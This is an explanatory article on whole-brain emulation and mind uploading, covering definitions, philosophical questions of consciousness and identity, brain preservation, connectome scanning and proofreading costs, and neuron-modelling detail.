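# Whole-brain emulation and mind uploading: what it would take, what it would be worth, and the arguments for and against

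## What uploading a mind means and what it assumes

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a computer model that reproduces its internal workings, so that the model behaves as the original would. People who speak of "mind uploading" usually also hope that the person will continue to exist in the model. Here, an upload means an emulation of a specific person's brain, built to keep that person's memories and character. The economist Robin Hanson calls this an "em".

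Nobody has uploaded a person or a mouse. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a lay introduction by Schons from October 2025, describes whole-brain models of a worm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly, and rates none of them as fully accurate. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

### The brain in brief

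A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, joined at more than 100 trillion points called synapses. Each neuron has branches called dendrites, which bring signals in from other cells, and an axon, which carries signals out. When enough input arrives, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of roughly a thousandth of a second that runs down the axon. When the spike reaches a synapse, where the axon meets the next cell, it usually releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have a strong effect and others almost none. The complete map of neurons and synapses is called the connectome.

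Synapses also change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. According to BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain*, connections among the neurons involved in a memory grow stronger the more a person recalls it, and weaken when the person does not. Neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, alter how neurons signal.

A model of the brain needs rules on two timescales. Forward dynamics govern how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds. Update rules govern how synapses and neurons change over minutes to weeks, and learning depends on them. A model with only forward dynamics is a frozen emulation, which could answer a question but not form a lasting memory of having heard it.

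### Emulation and simulation

The standard definitions of simulation and emulation come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). *Whole Brain Emulation* treats the brain as a system whose state x(t) changes by some rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting state, give the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its state also changes in the same way, meaning that F is the same as f apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

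No model of a brain could pass even the test for simulation if the test were applied strictly. As few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A model that meets this standard does something the original brain might have done, even if not exactly what it would have done.

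Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds too little information to determine the brain that wrote it.

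Recording more of a person's experience would not obviously help. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the brain's synaptic strengths, which number 10^14 or more, with a lifelong recording of a person's experience, which would contain fewer than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is at most about two bits per synapse, with none left to specify which neurons each synapse joins. A "digital self" that a service builds from a customer's messages is a simulation in this sense, however convincing it is.

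Where does a model stop being a simulation? The online summary of the same report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a list of minimum criteria:

- The model covers approximately the whole brain, which means at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. (The full text dated September 2025 asks only for 90% of neurons.)
- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome, synapse by synapse.
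- It distinguishes different types of cell.
- Each neuron is at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires but has no shape.
- It runs on the timescale of neural spiking.

These requirements are deliberately minimal. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model that meets them is only a candidate and may still be inaccurate. The list also omits plasticity, so an emulation whose connections never change could qualify. In the lay guide, Schons requires more of a "biologically faithful" emulation, including the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. The stricter list is the relevant one for uploading, because an uploaded person is supposed to go on living and learning.

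### From a brain to a running model

The usual proposal is scan-and-copy, and it has seven steps:

1. **Preserve.** Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, or freeze it, so that its fine structure stops changing.
2. **Scan.** They cut it into extremely thin slices and image each one sharply enough to show single synapses.
3. **Trace.** Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and notes its synapses, while people correct the mistakes.
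4. **Model.** Researchers give each neuron and synapse its equations and numbers, relying on recordings from living brains to learn what a given structure does.
5. **Run.** A computer works out the state of the whole network from one moment to the next.
6. **Give it a body.** Programmers connect the network to a simulated or robotic body, so that it has something to sense and something to move.
7. **Test.** Researchers compare the model's activity and behaviour with the original's.

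The sixth step is easy to underrate. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected an upload with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought crude eyes, ears and fingers might be enough for one that wrote novels or did mathematics. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* gives a good standard for testing a simulated worm. The model should react to a poke or a light as the real worm would, and keep doing so without its errors accumulating.

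Scanning a brain by slicing it is destructive, because slicing kills the brain if it is not already dead. A non-destructive scan would need far finer imaging of living tissue than anyone can now achieve. The other route is gradual replacement. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a version in which a tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and takes over its function. The device then moves to the next neuron, and continues until no biological neurons remain.

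Many people find gradual replacement less alarming, since there is no moment at which the brain stops and a copy starts. But it would be much harder to engineer. The devices would have to measure a living, changing brain while connecting to it seamlessly at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that anyone with such devices could use them to take a brain apart and scan it, and they do not expect gradual replacement to come first. For now it is mainly a thought experiment, which Chalmers uses to argue that uploads would be conscious.

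### What has to be true for it to work

Uploading a mind does not require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compares it to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can do this without knowing how the program works. Similarly, a team that knew how each small part of the brain responds to its neighbours, and how the parts connect, could in principle emulate the whole brain without a theory of intelligence.

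The comparison assumes that the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, the larger-scale behaviour stops depending on the details below. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom, but turbulent fluids don't. If the brain is like a turbulent fluid, a model at any practical level of detail would go wrong, and emulation would be infeasible. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions, which is some cause for worry because it shows that small events sometimes matter, though not that events inside the neuron have to be modelled molecule by molecule.

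Sandberg and Bostrom list further assumptions. Whatever the brain does that affects behaviour must be computable, it must be possible to understand the brain's parts one at a time, the computation must be able to run on a machine people could build, and the model must work without most of the body. These assumptions are all empirical, and attempting emulation is a way to test them. The matter is far from settled. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), the MIT doctoral student Jeffrey Brown says researchers do not agree on what a "good enough" model would be.

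### Three separate claims

Suppose every step works. A believer in uploading may then be claiming any of three things:

- The model would behave like the person.
- It would be conscious, in the sense that there would be something it is like to be it, as there is something it is like to taste chocolate or scrape a knee.
- It would be the same person, so that someone who went through the procedure would survive it.

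Sandberg and Bostrom treat behaving like the original person and being conscious as different levels of success. At the behavioural level, people who knew the original could not tell whether an answer came from the person or from the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom think reaching this level requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. Consciousness requires at least the assumption that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Many who accept this are functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on how a system's parts interact and not on what they are made of.

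In *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test*, a talk given at MIT, the neuroscientist Christof Koch allows that conventional computers could in principle simulate human-level behaviour but holds that they would experience nothing. Giulio Tononi and Koch had already written in *Consciousness* (2014) that digital computers would experience "next to nothing" even while running faithful simulations of the human brain. They base this on a theory that consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the machine, regardless of the program it runs.

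Anyone who agrees with them has little reason to accept the third claim either. As Chalmers puts it, if all that remains of a person is an upload that cannot be conscious, arguably the person no longer exists. It is also possible to reject only the third claim. Caitlin Lienkaemper, another of the MIT researchers interviewed by the McGovern Institute, accepts that a detailed enough simulation of a brain could in theory be conscious, but does not think that existing only as thoughts on a computer would be living "in a meaningful sense".

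Testing cannot settle this dispute, because an accurate upload of someone who says she is conscious will also say that she is conscious, as Koch would expect. Hanson predicts that many people will be convinced by this.

How much the dispute matters depends on what one wants from an upload. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer. If her upload drafts contracts as well as she did, the clients get what they paid for whether or not it feels anything, so an estimate of its economic output depends only on the first claim. Research on brain disease may need even less, because a model brain used to test drugs does not have to reproduce a particular person. The second claim matters to whether the upload's life is good for the upload and, on most views, to whether deleting it would wrong anyone. If the lawyer is dying and wants to know whether the procedure will save her, the answer also depends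 on the third claim, because a conscious copy with all her memories does not save her if it is not her, though her family might be glad of it.

### How the idea developed

The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that people would one day replace their brain cells with synthetic ones without interrupting consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants between lives. The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea to a popular audience in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes software replacing a conscious brain neuron by neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom date the first careful analysis to 1989, when the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report predicting that a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". Nearly four decades later, the largest piece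 of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Hanson's 1994 essay shifted the discussion from whether uploading could be done to what would follow if it came before human-level artificial intelligence. He argued that the population of copied workers would explode and wages would fall.

The 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg and Bostrom called a first draft, grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford the year before. They wanted to make claims about a speculative technology checkable, so they adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that whoever proposes an untested technology should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would expose them. Their reasons for studying emulation were partly scientific, since computational neuroscience would produce a working emulation if it fully succeeded, and partly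 economic, since even a small chance of copyable workers seemed worth studying. They also mentioned that emulation might provide back-up copies of people and clarify old questions in the philosophy of mind.

The next survey on that scale was the 2025 report, in which Zanichelli and colleagues found that recording, mapping and modelling had all advanced substantially since 2008, but estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They did not cover consciousness or the preservation of personality. Sandberg and Bostrom had also declined to examine consciousness and identity, so the field's two main technical surveys are relevant almost entirely to the claim about behaviour.

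## Preserving and scanning a human brain

An upload starts from a map of one person's synapses. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers tracing structures this fine usually ask for images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. Imaging a whole human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 litres, at 10 nanometres would produce 1.2 × 10^21 voxels.

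### Why the scan needs a dead brain

MRI can image a whole living brain without opening the skull, but its finest resolution is about a tenth of a millimetre. In mouse cortex, a cube that wide contains roughly 120 neurons and half a million synapses. Better magnets are unlikely to bring the resolution down to 10 nanometres, because the signal from each voxel shrinks in proportion to its volume and would fall by a factor of a trillion.

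Light microscopes can pick out single cells in a living animal's brain, but only near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. Two-photon microscopy uses infrared light, which scatters less than visible light. A fluorescent molecule lights up only if two photons reach it almost at once, which rarely happens outside the laser's focus, so the image stays sharp. The method works to a depth of 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopy reaches 1 to 1.3 millimetres but heats the tissue more. A human brain is about 93 millimetres from top to bottom. Even near the surface, these microscopes can't resolve details smaller than half a micrometre to a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), about the width of a whole synapse.

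Dead tissue has none of these limits. It holds still, a technician can cut it up, and the imaging can take years.

### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue starts to break down within minutes of death. Researchers prevent this in animals by pumping a fixative through the blood vessels as they kill the animal. The usual fixatives are aldehydes, such as glutaraldehyde, which bond neighbouring proteins together and hold the tissue's structure in place. Doing the same for a person is harder because most deaths are unplanned.

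Cryonics, the older approach, slows decay by cooling the brain. In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever give the rule of thumb that chemical reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C drop in temperature. Liquid nitrogen is 233 °C colder than the body, so by this rule an hour's worth of decay would take more than a thousand years. Ice crushes cells, so cryonics companies replace the blood with cryoprotectants, a kind of antifreeze, which make the tissue set like glass.

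The antifreeze also draws water out of the cells. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of a 2026 preprint, describes samples from a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before his legal death and was not treated until three hours after it. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples were severely shrunken but had no obvious ice damage, and researchers could still identify synapses. However, recognising a synapse is much easier than following the axon leading to it through thousands of images.

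Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy combined the two approaches. In their method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians pump aldehydes into the brain first and cryoprotectants second (Costandi 2026, *Afterlife*). The aldehydes fix the brain's structure in place before the cryoprotectants and the cold can distort it. The method won a prize for preserving a pig's brain, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* describes this as the first time anyone had preserved a large mammal's connectome in a form that could last for centuries.

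Song's company, Nectome, has since tried to make the method work for people. In 2018 its staff obtained the body of an elderly woman and began preserving her brain two and a half hours after she died. According to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*, the founder said the woman's brain was among the best preserved ever, but the delay had damaged it.

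Song and colleagues later tested the procedure on pigs and concluded in a 2026 preprint that it must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Future Timeline (2026) reports that in pigs treated in time, the team found intact membranes and clear synapses, and could trace the branches of neurons in three dimensions. But the evidence is thin. A commenter on *Less Dead*, the post in which Nectome announced its human service in March 2026, pointed out that the study used five pigs, that the first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube, and that only the last pig had the 14-minute delay. The team also judged each brain from a few sites under the microscope, although the condition of the other sites matters for an upload too.

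A 14-minute limit rules out most deaths, so Nectome plans to preserve people only after scheduled deaths and offers no emergency service. A terminally ill client would travel to Oregon, where physician-assisted dying is open to non-residents, and the team would begin once the client had died. The list price is $250,000, or $100,000 if bought in advance, and the company plans to set aside enough from each sale to pay for a century of storage. At the time of the announcement, it had preserved nobody. Costandi reported in October 2026 that Nectome still did not provide the service for which Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018.

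About half a dozen companies now sell preservation of the brain or the whole body. Costandi also cites a survey of more than 300 American physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for a future revival. The survey is better evidence that the idea has become respectable than that it will work, since few physicians have experience tracing neurons.

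Brain banks give some idea of the damage in people who die in the ordinary way. McKenzie (2026) examined cortex from eight banked human brains, with delays after death ranging from 40 minutes to 91 hours. Irregular empty spaces in the tissue became more common as the delay increased.

### Slicing and electron microscopy

Brain tissue shows little contrast under an electron beam, so technicians first soak it in osmium, a heavy metal that binds to cell membranes. Getting osmium evenly into a large piece of tissue without cracking it has long been difficult. *A Scalable Staining Strategy for Whole-Brain Connectomics* describes ODeCO, a 12-step protocol from the Lichtman laboratory at Harvard that stains a complete mouse brain without cracks. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, and technicians would have to cut it into slabs before staining it. Slabs a millimetre thick have worked reliably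 so far, but larger brains are harder to cut cleanly.

The microscope then images the tissue in layers, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. For some machines, a technician cuts the layers off beforehand, and the electron beam passes through each one. In others, the beam scans the exposed face of the block, and a diamond knife or a beam of ions then removes that face to reveal the next. A brain 93 millimetres high contains about three million layers of 30 nanometres. If the machine destroys each layer after imaging it, no layer can be imaged twice.

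The fastest machines split the electron beam into 91 smaller beams that work in parallel. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but sample changes and downtime bring the sustained rate down to between 100 and 200 million. At the upper figure, the arithmetic is as follows:

- **Mouse.** A brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels. At 2 × 10^8 voxels per second, one microscope needs 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years.
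- **Human.** A brain 2,400 times larger needs about 190,000 years.

Twenty microscopes could therefore scan a mouse brain in four years. This figure is Zanichelli and colleagues' projection from imaging rates, though people sometimes repeat it as though someone had done the scan. No mouse connectome exists. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 of these microscopes, and only a handful of institutions now own more than one or two.

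The largest completed connectomes are of fruit flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the latest, which covers a male's brain and nerve cord. An earlier map of a female's brain took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Davi Bock, whose laboratory took those images, is now building a service to run smaller projects for other biologists instead of trying to map a bigger brain.

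Besides being slow, electron microscopy produces grey images in which different receptor proteins look alike. A researcher can see a synapse and measure its size, but learns little about which chemicals it uses or how strongly it acts. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and only about 2 nanometres wide, are also easy to miss.

### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes cost far less, but they blur any detail smaller than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak a piece of fixed brain in chemicals that form a gel like the absorbent material in a nappy. They loosen the bonds that keep the tissue rigid and then add water. The gel swells in every direction, moving the tissue's molecules farther apart. After a twentyfold expansion, two points that were 15 nanometres apart are 300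 nanometres apart, and an ordinary microscope can distinguish them.

A whole human brain at this expansion would fill nearly ten cubic metres. In practice, laboratories expand sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick. A human brain would yield about 1,500 of these, which is far more manageable than three million, but each would still have to swell without distorting or tearing.

The swollen gel is mostly water, which leaves room for antibodies, molecules that each stick to a particular protein. Technicians attach fluorescent dyes to the antibodies, and a light microscope can tell the dyes apart by colour. Labelling several proteins at once is much harder in electron images because an electron microscope can't distinguish the dyes by colour.

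The most complete demonstration so far is LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They imaged mouse cortex and hippocampus at a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth, and traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. In the same tissue, they labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and another that reveals gap junctions. They also trained software to predict where some of the proteins are from the shape of the tissue alone, which could reduce staining. Other groups have labelled around 20 proteins in expanded tissue, but nobody yet knows which molecules a working model needs. In human tissue, McKenzie found that electron microscopy still showed synapses in finer detail, while expansion microscopy imaged larger volumes more quickly.

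LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope running all year would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. That is nearly five times the figure for electron microscopy, even though LICONN's voxels are 2.4 times as large.

The delay comes from the standard laboratory microscope that Tavakoli and colleagues used, however, and the chemistry does not depend on it. ExA-SPIM, a microscope that illuminates a whole sheet of expanded tissue at once, records voxels about 56 times as fast, which would reduce the 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000.

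| Method | Voxels per second | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 200 million | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | 17 million | 370 | 900,000 |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM speed (hypothetical) | 950 million | 7 | 16,000 |

Nobody has yet combined the two. ExA-SPIM's resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron, so the estimate in the last row holds only if it can become much sharper without slowing down. If technicians had to stain and image the tissue four times to record enough proteins, imaging would take 64,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000.

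X-rays are a third possibility, and would avoid most of the slicing because they pass through several millimetres of tissue. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of roughly ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), plans to image an entire human brain and has reached one cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, a single X-ray beam could finish in a little over two years. The planned resolution of 300 nanometres is enough to show cells and long-range connections but not individual synapses. Other groups have resolved single synapses with X-rays, though only in small samples and far too slowly for a whole brain.

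### Tracing and proofreading

To turn the images into a wiring diagram, software traces neurons from one image to the next. It makes two kinds of mistake, splitting one neuron into several and merging several into one. With images spaced 20 nanometres apart, a one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 of them. If the software averaged one error per 10,000 images, it would trace fewer than one in a hundred such axons without a mistake. Some human axons are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

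The cubic millimetre of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped in 2024 is the best indication of what this means in practice. Surgeons had taken the tissue from the temporal lobe of a patient with epilepsy. The researchers cut it into more than 5,000 sections and imaged them, producing 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of images. Software then identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. Expert reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the remaining mistakes, and the first release included only 104 corrected neurons.

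Checking 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. This extrapolation is crude. It may be too high, since about 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells that ought to be quicker to check. But the sample was a slab just 0.17 millimetres thick, so many axons left it before the reviewers had to follow them far, which may make the estimate too low. Correcting only the nearby branches of a large neuron's axon in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours.

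Mouse projects have run into the same difficulty. The MICrONS consortium imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread around 1,700. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and would take up to 17 years. For a brain of 70 million neurons, that proofreading would cost $100–300 per neuron.

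Those estimates are out of date, mainly because of PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google researchers released in 2025. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments of neurons. A neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons then scores each result on whether it has the branching and proportions of a real one, and the system discards the implausible joins that people used to have to find. On high-quality electron microscope images, PATHFINDER increased proofreading throughput 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If that rate held throughout a mouse brain, proofreading would take around 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, the rate for outsourced proofreaders, it would cost about $74 million instead of $7 billion or more.

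E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying a different way to make tracing easier. It uses viruses to give each neuron a random combination of marker proteins as a barcode. After expansion and staining, software can match two distant pieces of a neuron by their barcodes even if a section between them is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, which allow about 34 million combinations, some 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a cell they connect to. That is a small fraction of the brain's neurons, and position would help to tell many of them apart.

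Barcoding may suit mice better than people who want to be uploaded. Only living neurons can make the marker proteins, so a patient would need the virus before death. Even then, one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. PATHFINDER needs only the images, so unlike barcoding, it can be used on a brain that is already in storage.

Schons thinks these advances make a complete mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay Schons estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. The US National Institutes of Health has a slower official timeline. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

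### What a human connectome would cost

The 1986 worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost will fall to around $1 by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost roughly $86 billion. But this trend comes from worms, flies and fish, and mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. For rodents, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron with established methods.

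Schons reaches a similar total with a different method, scaling up from the mouse at today's equipment prices and assuming that software takes over nearly all the proofreading. The first human connectome would then cost about $100 billion, and later ones would cost tens of billions each because the microscopes would already exist. The cost of later scans matters more for uploading, because every person who wants to be uploaded needs a separate scan, while a neuroscientist may be satisfied with one typical human brain.

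An advanced electron microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each lasts five years, 190,000 microscope-years would require 38,000 machines, which would cost between $38 billion and $760 billion to buy and maintain.

Storage would be a large expense too. Uncompressed images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. That would leave around 20 exabytes, or 20 million terabytes, which the largest data-centre operators could probably store.

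The lowest estimates, of a few billion dollars, depend on expansion microscopy with fast optics. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so the 16,000 needed to scan a human brain in a year would cost $2.8–4 billion, excluding staff, storage and proofreading. Even at PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion at $10 an hour. A human connectome could therefore cost a few billion dollars only if software improves enough to do almost all of that proofreading.

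## Turning a scan into a working model

Even a perfect connectome would not be enough to run a simulation, because a model also needs equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and values for the parameters in those equations.

Take the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models that produces spikes. The voltage V across its membrane follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

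where I is the current coming in from its synapses. Incoming current pushes the voltage up by an amount that depends on the membrane's resistance R, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value V_rest at a speed that depends on τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. A modeller therefore needs τ, R, the resting voltage, the threshold and the reset voltage for every type of neuron, as well as the sign and strength of every synapse. Electron microscope images show none of the electrical values directly. Nor can a modeller simply count the synapses between two neurons and treat the total as the strength of the connection, as Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in *Connectomes*.

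### Filling in the missing numbers

Modellers often adjust the unknown values until the model does what the animal does, but a model that performs the task may still have the wrong values. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) compared real and shuffled wiring in a model of the fruit fly's learning centre. When Liu tuned each version freely, memory for smells was about 9 percentage points more accurate with the real wiring. When Liu allowed only values consistent with data from real flies, the real wiring did 9 points worse. At the values that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all, so something else in the model must be wrong.

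Recording the brain's normal activity is of limited help because many combinations of values can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to intervene, for example by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off while recording from others. However, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work showing that recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which of many possible behaviours a given wiring diagram has.

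Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if researchers had a well-preserved brain and recordings only from other members of the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded from that animal while it was alive, which is no longer possible for a brain already in storage. Only 7 to 12% of the people invited took part, and few neuroscientists have tried to emulate anything, so the numbers are best read as a sign of how divided the field is.

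### How much detail a neuron needs

The equations for forward dynamics are fairly well established. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the giant axon of a squid to work out how ion channels produce a spike, and modellers still use their equations. Researchers don't yet know how much of a neuron a model has to include.

| Model | What it tracks | What it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | One voltage | Roughly when the neuron fires |
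| Izhikevich point neuron | A voltage and a recovery variable | Bursts and other firing patterns |
| Hodgkin–Huxley point neuron | A voltage and the state of several ion channels | The shape and threshold of each spike |
| Multi-compartment neuron | The same, for each of two to thousands of segments | Electrical events in separate branches |
| Molecular dynamics | Individual atoms | The workings of a single channel, for microseconds at most |

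Molecular dynamics is far too slow for running a brain. Ion channels can take milliseconds to seconds to operate, and the best hardware simulates only a few microseconds. Molecular dynamics is instead useful for calculating parameters for the coarser models.

The practical choice is between modelling each neuron as a single point and dividing it into compartments. In support of the simpler option, Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled a whole fly brain with integrate-and-fire neurons and no training. Mammalian brains may need more detail. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound and then recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex. The response to sound had grown in the tuft dendrites, far from the cell body, but not in the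 basal dendrites close to it. A point neuron can't represent that difference, because it has no separate branches. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron, rather than a thousand, may be enough in many situations.

Synapses raise the same problem. In the simplest models each synapse has a fixed strength, but a real synapse that fires repeatedly may run short of neurotransmitter and weaken for up to a few seconds. A common model treats the transmitter as a pool that drains with use and refills. These brief changes are part of the forward dynamics and fade on their own, unlike the lasting changes involved in learning.

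How would anyone know that a level of detail is enough? The obvious answer is to keep adding detail until the model's predictions stop improving, provided that the predictions are hard ones. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose tests at three scales:

- **Synapse:** how strongly the receiving neuron responds, including after a drug changes the release of neurotransmitter.
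- **Cell:** how fast a neuron fires for a given input, and how that changes when a drug alters its ion channels.
- **Circuit:** how activity across many neurons shifts when experimenters stimulate some of them.

The model must predict the effects of interventions that were not in its training data, because a flexible enough model can fit almost any data it is trained on. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. They say the programme fails if the method fails even there.

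### Whether membrane proteins need labels

A scan that only has to show the shapes of neurons is much cheaper than one that also has to identify their proteins. The main technical question in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, was whether shape is enough. The discussion was about a plan by David Dalrymple (davidad) to upload people before 2040, partly to speed up AI safety research. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and the researcher Lisa Thiergart also took part.

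Davidad began with an argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry:

1. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond more quickly still.
2. In that time, chemicals can't diffuse much farther than across the gap at a synapse.
3. So any fast signalling away from synapses must be electrical.
4. Electrical signalling needs a voltage difference, and in tissue that exists only across membranes.
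5. So thought depends on synapses and membranes, and a model can leave out gene regulation and most of what happens inside the cell.

Davidad thinks a working model needs more than a map of the membranes, which many people would consider enough. Proteins embedded in the membrane turn neurotransmitters into electrical signals, start and end spikes, and release the next dose of transmitter. Davidad expects at least dozens of kinds of these proteins to differ in ways that matter, such as how fast they act or which ions they respond to. If so, a scan would also have to measure how densely each kind covers each part of every neuron.

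The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has a more convenient hypothesis. As davidad describes it, the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, and each type can be identified by its shape and behaves in roughly the same way at every synapse. If so, researchers could measure the proteins once for each type and look them up afterwards. Davidad doubts this because much of what a person remembers probably lies in differences between synapses on the same neuron. Two synapses with different histories can have different numbers of receptors even if the cells are of the same type. The size of a synapse might still reveal how many receptors it has.

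The cost of a scan depends heavily on whether proteins must be labeled or can be inferred from shape. X-ray imaging is fast but can distinguish very few labels. Davidad estimated that X-ray equipment for scanning a human brain in ten years would cost about $3 billion, assuming a tenfold increase in speed, while expansion microscopy would need 600,000 microscopes at a cost of $120 billion. Faster microscopes would narrow the gap. Before researchers could safely skip the labels in a full scan, they would have to label proteins in some tissue from every brain area and confirm that shape predicts them.

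Davidad thought there was about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be. Thiergart was more worried about glia, because they affect how synapses transmit and how fast signals travel along axons. Sandberg thought glia might do a lot of slow computation, which would add more to the memory a model needs than to the processing. He also warned that researchers could spend years adjusting the parameters of a wrong model to get a good fit.

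### Predicting function from structure

The best evidence for the convenient view comes from a 2021 experiment by Holler and colleagues. They measured the strength of connections in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. The software that Tavakoli and colleagues trained to locate some proteins from the shape of the tissue also supports this view, though a modeller who knows where a protein is still doesn't know how much current it will pass.

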